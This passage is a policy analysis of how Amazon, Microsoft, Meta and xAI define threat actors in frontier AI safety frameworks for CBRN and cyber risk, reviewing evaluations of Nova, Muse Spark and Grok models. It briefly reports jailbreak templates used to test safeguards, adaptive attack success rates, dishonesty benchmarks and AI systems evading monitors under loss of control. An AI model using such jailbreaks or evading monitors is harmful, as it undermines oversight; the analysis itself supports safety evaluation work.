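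Almost everyone in the world is a "non-subject matter expert". The phrase includes a shopkeeper, and it may also include a scientist from another field, such as a physicist who wants to make a biological weapon. How capable a model must be to reach the threshold depends on which of these people Amazon means. The threshold is much higher if the model has to enable a *typical* non-expert than if it only has to enable *some* non-expert. In the second case, evaluators should test the most able non-experts, perhaps molecular biologists who have never worked with pathogens. The "subject" is unclear too, since the threshold covers four kinds of weapon and a radiochemist might be an expert on only one.

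Amazon's more specific cyber threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with "undergraduate level understanding of offensive cyber activities or operations". To reach the threshold, a model must enable this person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their development and exploitation.

Amazon's description refers to a person's understanding, not their degree, so a self-taught hacker could qualify, while a computer science graduate who had never studied security might not. An evaluator could test for that understanding with an exam from an undergraduate security course, which makes the description a better guide for recruiting participants than Microsoft's "low-to-medium skilled".

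Microsoft explains its skill terms for weapons but not for cyberattacks, while Amazon does the opposite. Neither company gives a reason. Amazon may have found the cyber example easier to write because universities teach offensive security but not how to build weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft's table shows that a related degree can be used to describe weapons skills instead.

### Nova Premier: experts grade the answers

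Amazon has published evaluations of two Nova models under its framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers the first. For the weapons study, Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety, and the study had no non-expert participants.

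Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon judged the model safe for public release.

The study's design couldn't support a stronger conclusion about the threat actor. Amazon's threshold concerns both the quality of the instruction and what a non-subject matter expert could do with it. Experts can grade the instruction, but nobody tried to use it, and the study had no comparison group with only public tools. The completeness score partly guards against gaps that an expert would fill without noticing, but it still depends on experts imagining what other people need.

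### Nova 2.0 Lite: nearly 800 participants

Amazon's next evaluation was much larger. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

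Krishna and colleagues don't describe the participants' education, so a reader can't tell what kind of non-expert the result applies to. The benchmarks don't show this either. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory problems on which expert virologists average 22.1%. A model that outscores experts may be a good source of advice, but the score doesn't show whether a beginner could follow it.

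The word "overall" could also mislead. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that enabled someone to produce and deploy a radiological weapon would cross it even if the model was useless for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The verdict may well be correct, since better plans don't necessarily amount to a working weapon. It would be wrong only if Nemesys had let safe results for three kinds of weapon outweigh a dangerous result for the fourth.

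Both Nova papers shorten the framework's description of the weapons actor, and they treat the cyber actor inconsistently.

| Document | CBRN actor | Cyber actor |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, February 2025 | "non-subject matter expert" | "moderately skilled actor", with an undergraduate-level example |
| Nova Premier, July 2025 | "non-expert" | None |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 | "non-expert" | "non-expert" in the definition; "moderately skilled actors" in the verdict |

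In both papers, Amazon's researchers present "non-expert" as part of the framework's own CBRN definition. The term is close to the framework's longer wording, but it makes scientists from other fields easier to overlook. A physicist who wants to make a biological weapon is clearly not an expert in biology, but calling them a "non-expert" without qualification is less natural.

The change to the cyber actor could have a larger effect. If evaluators took "non-expert" to mean a complete beginner, they might clear a model that had crossed the threshold in Amazon's framework. However, the verdict on Nova 2.0 Lite returns to "moderately skilled actors", so the shorter definition may just be careless drafting.

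It is unclear whether either cyber evaluation involved anyone with that level of skill. Amazon's own security teams tried to build malware with Nova Premier and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. For Nova 2.0 Lite, testers used Hack The Box, a platform with realistic networks to attack. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work with it. The paper doesn't give that person's background.

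Testing with professionals is a reasonable way to show that a model is below the threshold, because if they can't get dangerous help from it, moderately skilled people probably can't either. It is less useful for showing that a model has crossed the threshold, because a professional who succeeds may have needed little help from the model. Amazon also based its conclusion about Nova Premier partly on the model's refusals and content filters. These are evidence that the safeguards work, but the framework calls for a separate test of the model's maximum capability.

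### Who counts as a non-subject matter expert?

Amazon's most detailed explanation of skill levels came in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers from Amazon and Nemesys, define a non-subject matter expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a science that underlies CBRN weapons. They set a minimum and maximum level of education or training for each kind of weapon.

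| Weapon | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related life science |
| Radiological | One college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with relevant courses |
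| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

These criteria are precise enough for another team to recruit a similar group. For chemical and biological weapons, they also allow equivalent professional or recreational experience at the upper limit, which partly accounts for self-taught people.

The researchers divided the study's 527 usable participants into three groups. One group planned an attack with only a conventional search engine, and another used the model from the start. The third first planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Participants played an assigned attacker, usually a lone person with $7,500, so the researchers also specified the group size and resources, which Amazon's phrase does not specify.

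Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The researchers called uplift material if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The improvement had to meet both conditions for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise.

Only radiological weapons met this test. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the weapon. Good instruction therefore didn't guarantee that participants wrote much better plans, which supports Nemesys' caution about Nova Premier. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content moderation, the model scored below the thresholds in a follow-up test.

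The paper doesn't name the model. It may be Nova 2.0 Lite, because Nemesys found the same pattern with that model, but the reported numbers of participants differ.

Gupta and colleagues also had to interpret "reliably". They based the required success rate on how often past plots had led to the use of a weapon, which gave 55% for chemical weapons and 7% for radiological ones. The more pessimistic of two expert panels put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 11% for chemical plans and 23% for radiological plans. The chemical plans were far below the 55% requirement but would have met the 7% one. A 7% chance is not reliable in any ordinary sense, though a low requirement is cautious. The separate test for material uplift, which doesn't depend on these rates, also singled out radiological weapons.

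The education limits have a larger effect on what the study can show. The next table shows how Microsoft's and Amazon's descriptions apply to five hypothetical people who want to make a known biological weapon.

| Person | Microsoft's skill level | Fits Amazon's phrase? | Eligible for the biological study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper with no scientific training | Low | Yes | No, too little training |
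| Second-year biology student | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Biology graduate | Medium | Probably | No, too much training |
| Physicist with a doctorate and one course in cell biology | Medium | Yes | Apparently |
| Virologist with a doctorate | Expert | No | No, too much training |

People like the shopkeeper are excluded on the assumption that they couldn't turn the model's guidance into action. That is plausible for current models, but Microsoft's Critical level leaves the question open, and evaluators will need to test it as models get better at explaining and troubleshooting.

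The case for excluding the graduate is weaker. The authors argue that people with medium or high skill could already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. But a control group largely solves this problem. If graduates can write good plans without the model, they will score well in the control group too, and the measured uplift will be smaller. The authors also argue that safety frameworks cover people whom a model would newly enable. That is a good reason to leave out the virologist, but many biology graduates can't make a weapon today, and a model could newly enable them too.

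Anthropic also uses a finished undergraduate degree as its example of a basic technical background. The study's finding of no material uplift for biological weapons is evidence about people who have taken a few courses. A graduate might understand more of the same model's advice and gain more from it.

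## Meta: skill levels combined with group size and resources

Microsoft and Amazon describe threat actors mainly by skill. Meta adds group size and, for the most harmful weapons, the group's resources. The current wording comes from version 2.0 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's *Frontier AI Framework* on 7 April 2026.

Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a known chemical weapon to people who couldn't make one before. It then works out how a model could help cause it, and turns each path into a threat scenario that includes the threat actor. Finally, it lists the "enabling capabilities" a model would need in that scenario and designs tests for them.

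There are good reasons to work in this order. The framework should need less rewriting, because models' capabilities change every few months but the disasters a developer wants to prevent stay much the same. Scenarios also help evaluators, who can often stage a harmless version if they know how many people are working together and what they are trying to do. Meta includes an outcome only if it can define at least one scenario that evaluators can simulate.

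A model reaches Meta's High level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any one scenario. In practice, the scenario a model can most easily help with sets the threshold, so that scenario's description of the actor matters most.

### Three chemical and biological outcomes

The table groups the wording of version 2.0 by outcome. Meta leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out for now, arguing that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials.

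| Outcome | Weapon | Actor | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Known, medium-impact, biological or chemical | "Small cells" of "low or moderate skill actors" | Complex scientific work, or making a low-impact attack more harmful |
| CB 2 | High-impact, biological or chemical, equivalent to known agents | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Obtaining an agent and scaling up production, or upgrading a weaker agent |
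| CB 3 | High-impact, biological, with novel capabilities | "A group with extensive resources", which the outcome calls "high-skilled" | Developing a new agent faster |

The table includes skill, group size and resources, but Meta doesn't define any of them precisely. A small cell could have two members or ten. A "well-resourced" group could have $1 million or $100 million, and "extensive resources" could mean more than "well-resourced" or the same thing. Meta doesn't mention resources for CB 1, so an evaluator would have to decide whether the small cell can afford a laboratory.

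Meta uses levels of education to describe the model rather than the threat actors. The enabling capabilities for CB 1 include graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical information for "a non-expert audience". The list for CB 2 also includes PhD-level knowledge, although the actors there are highly skilled, so an evaluator can't simply infer that the actors lack the knowledge listed. Perhaps Meta means trained scientists from a neighbouring field, like Anthropic's well-resourced team that lacks a scarce specialist, but it doesn't say so.

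The table also differs from the introduction, where Meta writes that its scenarios distinguish between "high- and low-skill actors" and that it has considered both state and non-state actors. The table adds a "moderate" skill level and does not mention states. The added level may not matter much, because Meta always pairs it with "low". A state could count as a group with extensive resources. Meta expects future versions to reflect a better understanding of state actors.

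Meta joins the two lower skill levels with "or" in some places and "and" in others. If "or" is correct, a model that helps only moderately skilled people is enough for CB 1, but if "and" is correct, the model must also help unskilled people and would probably need to be far more capable. The "or" reading is more natural, but the outcome itself uses "and".

Some threat actors don't fit any row. A leading virologist who works alone with little money is too skilled for CB 1 and has neither the group nor the resources for CB 2. Meta could reply that a model able to help this person would usually help a well-resourced group too, but that isn't certain, because the group starts with more ability and may gain less. A rich but unskilled group is also hard to place, though it would probably fall under CB 1 if "small cells" can have money.

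### What changed between the two versions

Meta (2025) used almost the same phrases to describe actors in version 1.1 of the earlier framework, dated 3 February 2025. Most of the changes are to what the actors do.

| Part | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1, first scenario | Small cells gain "scientific and operational capabilities" | Small cells gain "scientific capabilities" |
| CB 1, second scenario | Small cells "consistently execute" complex wet-lab protocols | Small cells make "otherwise low-impact attacks" more harmful |
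| CB 2, weapon | Biological | Biological or chemical |
| CB 2, second scenario | The group improves a "medium-impact" biological agent | The group upgrades a "lower-impact" agent |
| CB 3, scenario | A group with extensive resources develops a novel agent faster | No change |

Meta doesn't mention any of these edits in its change log. The most important one removed the wet-lab scenario, which was about whether a small cell could reliably do laboratory work with liquids, chemicals or biological samples. An evaluator could have tested this by giving volunteers a model and a harmless protocol and counting how often they completed it. Meta might still have had to define "low skill" to recruit the volunteers, but success would have been easy to recognise.

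The cell in the new scenario wants to increase the impact of a low-impact attack, so it may already have a crude weapon or know how to get one, while the cell in the old scenario could be starting from nothing. Success is also harder to observe, because evaluators can safely ask volunteers to grow a harmless microbe but can't safely measure whether an attack would have hurt more people. They would have to rely on experts' estimates, which fits poorly with Meta's requirement that scenarios be possible to simulate.

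The change still has some merit, because people can cause serious harm without mastering laboratory work, and a threshold that depended on such mastery might have been reached too late. Dropping "operational" from the first scenario also lets a model reach the threshold sooner, since it can now qualify by supplying the science alone. Meta still considers operations, and version 2.0 adds knowledge of operational methods to the capabilities it looks for.

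Meta also made several smaller edits that take the emphasis off the actor:

- Version 1.1 defined threat scenarios as descriptions of how "different threat actors" might achieve a catastrophic outcome. Version 2.0 defines them as real-world events, with threat actors included "as relevant".
- When preparing a model for testing, Meta used to consider the tools that "a particular threat actor" might use. It now considers the tools that anyone could use.
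- It used to say it might consider a threat actor's ability to overcome barriers such as access to laboratories. It still considers this ability, but no longer says whose it is.

Version 2.0 probably uses general wording because it also covers loss of control, where an AI system might evade its monitors without any human attacker. This wording is less suitable for weapons, because getting access to a laboratory is a serious barrier for a small cell but may be no barrier for a well-resourced group.

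### What the actor could already do

Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if it can't currently happen as described, for example at that scale, for that cost or by "that threat actor", so this criterion depends partly on who the actor is.

Making a known chemical weapon isn't new for a state with a chemical weapons programme, but it would be new for a small cell of people with little training. The criterion therefore gives Meta's skill terms a rough meaning, which the table doesn't. Actors of "low and moderate skill" must at least be people who can't do these things unaided, so they are defined by what they lack, as is Amazon's "non-subject matter expert".

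The same reasoning may explain why the table lists no states. A state that already produces a high-impact biological agent would gain nothing new from CB 2. It could still gain from CB 3, where the weapon itself is novel.

Meta has also changed the baseline. In version 1.1, it was what was possible "with existing tools and resources", which could have included a competitor's chatbot. Version 2.0 adds "but without access to general-purpose AI". The new baseline, like Google DeepMind's, stays fixed when competitors release new models.

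However, Meta uses a different baseline when it defines uplift studies, in which the control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In a made-up example, a small cell has a 5% chance of success with books and the internet, 40% with a competitor's model, and 45% with Meta's new model. Meta's model then adds 40 percentage points compared with books and the internet, but only five compared with the competitor's model.

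The first baseline is useful for measuring how dangerous the model is, and the second for measuring how much its release would add to existing risk. But the second makes it easier for each developer to conclude that its own model adds little, even if the models together add a great deal. Meta doesn't explain how it would reconcile the two.

### Cyber scenarios without an actor

Meta describes small cells and well-resourced groups in its weapons scenarios but names no human actor in its three cyber scenarios. The first involves compromising an organisation's network, the second involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in popular software, and the third involves large-scale scams such as "pig butchering", in which a criminal gains a victim's trust over a long period before taking their money.

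For cyber threats, Meta uses cost and time as criteria where its weapons table uses skill. A model contributes to an attack on a network if it makes the attack possible for "significantly less cost and/or time" than without frontier AI. Meta adds that the software flaws it has in mind would normally take "human expert teams one month or more" to find.

Meta doesn't explain the omission. One reason is probably automation, as with the three earlier frameworks. Another may be price, since Meta compared the model's cost with that of "services on black market" in version 1.1. People who can't hack can pay someone who can, so an attacker's own skill may matter less than the price. A scenario based on price also covers both amateurs and intelligence agencies without describing either.

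In version 2.0, Meta replaced the black-market price with whatever is feasible "within the ecosystem" without frontier AI. The new wording covers more than hired hackers, but Meta's failure to say whose costs count becomes a bigger problem. If an attack costs $50,000 to buy, $10,000 for a skilled gang to carry out itself, and $8,000 with the model, the model is clearly much cheaper under the old wording. Under the new wording, it is much cheaper for the buyer but only slightly cheaper for the gang.

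Meta uses the expert teams to measure difficulty, so they don't need to resemble the attacker. But Meta doesn't specify a team size. A month's work by two people is very different from a month's work by 20, and an evaluator could justify using either size.

These gaps matter less than they would in the weapons table, because Meta turns the first two cyber scenarios into tests with numerical thresholds. It begins with simple hacking challenges and measures "pass@10", the probability that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If a model reaches 75% in any category of challenge, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves to more realistic tests. Otherwise, the model stays at "moderate or lower".

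The 75% requirement is stricter on models than it might sound. For a single challenge, the formula is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. A model with a *p* of only 13% would reach about 75%.

In the harder tests, a model reaches High for network attacks if it completes at least one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network without triggering standard defences. For software flaws, it must produce a working exploit for a critical vulnerability in popular software. An evaluator could run most of these tests without knowing who the attacker is. Deciding whether a vulnerability is "critical" still takes judgement, because it must be one that could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

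Once a model has crossed the threshold, Meta plans to study how the capability affects attackers and defenders, given their "motivation, funding, and skill". The findings could influence who gets access, since Meta may offer a model to defenders, such as major software providers, before others.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

A description of a threat actor is only useful if the framework also specifies how much help the actor must receive for a model to reach a given risk level. In version 1.1, a model was rated Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, in which case Meta would stop development. A model that gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario was rated High, and Meta wouldn't release it until mitigations had reduced the risk.

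The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a commentary published three days after version 1.1, objects that "uniquely" is unclear. It questions whether a model would still count as uniquely enabling a scenario if another model could enable it too, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves.

In Meta's appendix, a model met the Critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is worrying because, read literally, it means that two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would be Critical, since an attacker could use the other one.

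The answer to the second question depends on the actor. In CB 1, the actors have low or moderate skill, so what experts could do unaided is irrelevant unless experts join them. The objection is much stronger for CB 2 and CB 3, where the actors are experts themselves. If a well-resourced group had even a small chance of succeeding alone, Meta could have argued that a model that doubled the group's chances didn't uniquely enable its success, and so fell short of Critical.

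The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step might avoid some mitigations. This objection is fair for the Critical rating, because Meta first tested whether all the capabilities were present and investigated whether the model could enable the scenario only if they were. But a model that greatly helped with one step could still be rated High, which was enough to block its release.

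Version 2.0 answers much of this criticism. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as "a material factor in a given outcome". Two competing models can both be material factors, and so can a model that helps experts who already had some chance of success. Meta no longer says all the enabling capabilities must be present. It has also added loss of control to the risks it covers, which addresses the Center's complaint that the first framework covered only misuse.

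The answer is incomplete, though. Meta doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as "material". It also keeps "uniquely enable" as one route to Critical, for deployment risks that it can't mitigate. Meta has removed the literal reading by deleting the sentence about "this particular model" from the definition. But the definition still refers to "an essential controlling factor" and leaves unclear whether a competitor's model would matter. The change also makes less difference at High than Meta's change log suggests, because High was already based on uplift.

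At the same time, Meta changed what happens at each level. Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is partly in the labels, since the old framework also allowed Meta to proceed after reducing the risk. Even so, the new wording makes it easier for a model to reach the upper levels and for Meta to continue once one does.

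### How Meta tested the Muse models

When Meta announced version 2.0, it promised reports that would explain its risk assessments and where its evaluations had fallen short. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) is detailed enough to show how Meta applied "low and moderate skill."

Some of the chemical and biological tests measure knowledge useful in both ordinary science and weapons work. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average, and also beat experts on similar tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. On a separate biology test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, it scored 88.4%, while experts had scored about 60% on a subset.

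Other tests cover bottlenecks, the steps that would normally stop an attacker. Meta developed 44 of these tests with Faculty, an outside firm. Experts wrote a points-based marking scheme for each test, and another AI model graded the answers. Meta called an average score of at least 50% "possibly enabling" and one of at least 70% "likely enabling".

| Area | Tasks | Tasks where Muse Spark was at least "possibly enabling" |
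|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 |
| Operational execution, such as planning and security | 13 | 12 |

These tests are closer to the threat scenarios than general science questions are. But like Amazon's expert-graded study of Nova Premier, they don't show which threat actors the answers would enable. Meta's chemical and biological assessment doesn't include a trial in which people of low or moderate skill used the model, although the company's framework lists uplift studies as a possible next step when a model does well in initial tests.

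Meta's classification of the tests doesn't separate the actors either. It assigns all three sets of bottleneck tasks, and all but one of the general science evaluations, to both CB 1 and CB 2. Meta therefore has to use the same score to judge what the model could do for a small cell of amateurs and for a well-resourced group of experts. The exception is BioDesign Tools, which tests a model's use of specialised biology software and counts towards CB 2 and CB 3.

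Meta rated Muse Spark High before safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one or more scenarios. The rating was cautious, given the weak evidence about the actor. Meta asked a separate group of consultants to review some of the tasks and answers, and their feedback supported the view that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers. But it's still unclear whether Meta expected the model to help the small cell, the expert group or both.

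The report also describes CB 1 slightly differently from the framework, even though Meta published them only three weeks apart. "Known medium-impact" weapons became "low/medium-impact" ones. The new phrase includes less harmful attacks, which a less capable model could support, and no longer requires the weapon to be known.

Meta didn't fully assess CB 3, because Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products and not through an API, which would let outside developers connect the model to their own tools. Meta said it would do so when a future deployment made it necessary. Muse Spark 1.1 did come with an API, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still applies the High rating only to CB 1 and CB 2. The model's average score on BioDesign Tools had risen from 39.2 to 55.2, so a verdict on the group with extensive resources would have been useful.

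The attackers in Meta's safeguard tests need different skills from those in the weapons table, which is sensible because someone who is good at jailbreaking may know little about chemistry. In the framework, Meta says it will assume "competent, incentivized adversaries" who use the best available methods to get past a model's refusals. These methods include jailbreaks for products without public model weights. For releases with public weights, Meta also assumes that attackers can retrain the model.

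For biological questions, however, Meta tested Muse Spark's safeguards with five fixed attack templates, including poems and a jailbreak persona. With the product's extra safeguards, Muse Spark refused more than 92% of dangerous requests under each attack, far above the 40% that Meta gives as an example requirement. A beginner could copy a fixed template, but a more competent attacker would adapt to the model's answers. Meta plans to investigate adaptive attacks for chemical and biological topics. On general harmful requests, they succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without the extra safeguards, so the attacker's skill probably matters.

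For a variant of the model, Meta again couldn't rule out High chemical and biological risk before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

Meta changed its cyber rating to High for Muse Spark 1.1 as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that level out. Meta reports that the new model achieved a pass@10 of 97% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges it uses as its simple test, compared with 79% for the original Muse Spark. The model did much worse on harder tests. It produced working exploits for only five of 869 known vulnerabilities within two hours, and it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts at long attacks across several machines.

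The outside security firm Irregular did consider who would benefit. In *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it concludes that the model notably helps highly skilled practitioners with complex tasks but is less suited to "assisting low-capability threat actors". It judges that the model doesn't materially change the cyber threat. Irregular's finding about skill levels would be evidence for a lower rating if Meta's cyber scenarios specified low-skilled attackers, as its first weapons outcome does, but would support Meta's caution if they specified experts.

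## xAI: measuring the model instead of defining the actor

Meta names no attacker in its cyber scenarios and relies largely on test scores instead. xAI, which develops the Grok models, took a similar approach to biological and chemical weapons, for which all the developers discussed so far describe an actor. From August 2025, its threshold was a limit on how often Grok could answer dangerous questions. In June 2026, xAI removed the limit and did not publish a comparable replacement.

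xAI is now part of SpaceX and has also traded as SpaceXAI. By October 2026 it was signing customer contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). All of its safety frameworks use the name xAI.

### The case for leaving the actor out

Evaluators can recount if they disagree about whether a model answered more than 5% of a list of questions, but they may never settle a disagreement about whether a volunteer is "moderately skilled". The question test also needs no volunteers, so a developer can repeat it on every new version of a model. Its result doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

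A limit on answers also suits chatbots because Grok usually can't tell whether a user is a shopkeeper or a virologist, so its refusals have to work against both. They also cover people nobody thought to describe, such as the virologist with little money who fits none of Meta's three weapons outcomes.

xAI doesn't explicitly defend leaving out the actor, but its frameworks contain a possible reason. It has argued that a developer can't easily foresee everything the public will do with a model, and that most conversations are private, so outsiders rarely see misuse and report it. A developer with so little information about its users might well describe the dangerous ones badly.

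The case is weaker if outsiders can't get the test questions. Several of the tests xAI has used are public, but the one it used for its refusal limit was internal. xAI could have fixed this fairly easily by giving the questions to an independent tester without publishing them.

### How the wording and the limits changed

The table lists how each edition describes people who might misuse a model and the numeric limits it sets. The table leaves out model theft, for which xAI does name the attackers it wants to stop.

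| Edition | Actor words | Numeric limits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | None | Example maximum scores on six biology and hacking tests; example limits on dishonesty and on undesirable values |
| Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | "bad actor"; "malicious actor" | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
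| Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025 | The same | The same |
| Frontier AI Framework, 30 June 2026 | "malicious actors"; "less sophisticated actors"; "well-resourced" ones; "state-level adversaries" | None |

The June 2026 edition appears to be the latest.

In the draft, xAI wrote each maximum score as "X%", alongside an example value for X and a reference score.

| Test | Example limit | Reference score |
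|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1%, expert virologists |
| ProtocolQA, on repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench, on finding mistakes in protocols | 20% | 38.4%, average expert |
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, the leading model in 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber, on hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |

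Three of the reference scores come from human experts, and each corresponding example limit is between about half and two-thirds of the experts' score. So the framework still refers to people, but as a benchmark for the model's knowledge rather than as its possible users.

xAI wrote that Grok's safeguards would be adequate only if its scores stayed within the limits. A model could meet the limits either because it didn't know the answers or because it refused to give them. The difference matters if someone finds a jailbreak, which can stop the model from refusing but can't give it knowledge it lacks.

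xAI edited the draft within weeks. In the first version, xAI would let Grok answer dangerous requests only for vetted users, such as safety auditors. The edition of 20 February added an exception for information that is "readily and easily available, including by an internet search". How easy a search is depends on who is searching, because a virologist knows terms that a beginner doesn't. OpenAI deals with this by asking whether a non-specialist would struggle to find the information. xAI named no searcher, and it kept the exception until June 2026.

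### One limit on answers

In its finished August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) replaced the six maximum scores with a single refusal limit. It worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to build a list of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions before xAI would release it.

xAI's other limit is a dishonesty rate below one half on the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The requirement is lenient. xAI uses it for loss of control, so it doesn't require a threat actor.

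In the August framework, xAI also described the events it most wanted to prevent as those causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) switched to the definition in California's frontier AI law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An evaluator could not directly test a model against either pair of numbers before release.

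The words "bad actor" and "malicious actor" describe only intent, which matters little here because xAI's refusal test has no participants to choose.

For cyberattacks, xAI again compared its models with a person. It reported that independent testers had found the models below "the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional" at tasks that chain many exploits together. It therefore relied on its basic refusal policy, under which models decline requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm.

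The comparison doesn't justify the conclusion on its own. A model with half a professional's ability could still help a beginner a great deal. Amazon's cyber threshold describes someone with only an undergraduate understanding, so the same model could be well below xAI's yardstick and still above Amazon's threshold.

### June 2026: more actors and no numbers

The current framework describes threat actors in more detail than any earlier edition. xAI (2026) expects both "independent malicious actors" and "state-level adversaries" to misuse models for cyberattacks. It says that AI lowers barriers for less sophisticated actors and could speed up the operations of well-resourced ones, including advanced persistent threat groups. These are skilled hacking groups, often backed by a state, that break into chosen targets and stay there undetected for long periods.

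These phrases describe the risk, but no threshold depends on them. xAI states that frontier models connected to suitable tools can already give "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and planning attacks. If OpenAI concluded that one of its models gave small organisations this uplift, it could move the model up a tier. In xAI's framework, the conclusion leads only to general measures such as testing, refusal training, filters and monitoring.

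xAI does refer to tiers. Before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds a safety margin. It also considers extra evidence when deciding whether "a threshold has been reached". But it doesn't set out a single tier or threshold anywhere in the document. The limits on answers and dishonesty have gone, as have the figures for deaths and damage and the names of the benchmarks.

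This approach has some merit, because a published number can tempt a developer to train for the test, and benchmarks become outdated quickly. xAI still promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, and bases that decision on all the available evidence, including attempts by human experts to break the safeguards. It may also have detailed tiers in an internal document.

But secrecy isn't necessary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on risk tiers that covers the same four areas: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The best reason for leaving out the actor was that outsiders could check a number instead, but since June 2026 xAI's framework has included neither a number nor a definition of the actor. The company also received one of three failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though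 that grade covers its safety work as a whole.

xAI also changed which prompts get heightened safeguards. Until June, the safeguards applied to prompts that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence or weapons development. They now apply to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread such weapons. Read literally, the new wording works best against careless attackers, because careful ones would hide their intent.

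### Grok 4.6 and the missing thresholds

Six weeks after the June framework took effect, xAI released a model that it said was below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the framework defines these thresholds. The June edition contains none, the December edition sets limits only on refusals and dishonesty, and the card doesn't give the thresholds either.

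Judging by Grok 4.6's scores, any thresholds xAI now uses are probably high. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the expert average and more than four times the draft's example limit. It also scored 90.0% on WMDP-Bio and 90.1% on WMDP-Cyber, where the draft's example limits were 65% and 50%. These scores don't show that xAI broke a rule, because the draft's limits were only examples and applied to models with safeguards. If xAI now has a threshold for the virology test and Grok 4.6 is below it, the threshold must be above 67.4%.

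xAI concludes from these results that the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". This is an actor phrase, and it names the person who probably has least to learn. Even if the conclusion is right, a novice might gain much more. It isn't obviously right, since a model that outscores virologists threefold on laboratory problems might be useful to them too. xAI could argue that good answers don't replace practical skill or equipment.

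An uplift study could test that. The June framework lists "human uplift studies" among the methods xAI may use, but the card doesn't report one. To run such a study, xAI would have to decide whom to recruit, so it would need the kind of threat actor description that it left out of its thresholds.

### Safeguards at the bottlenecks

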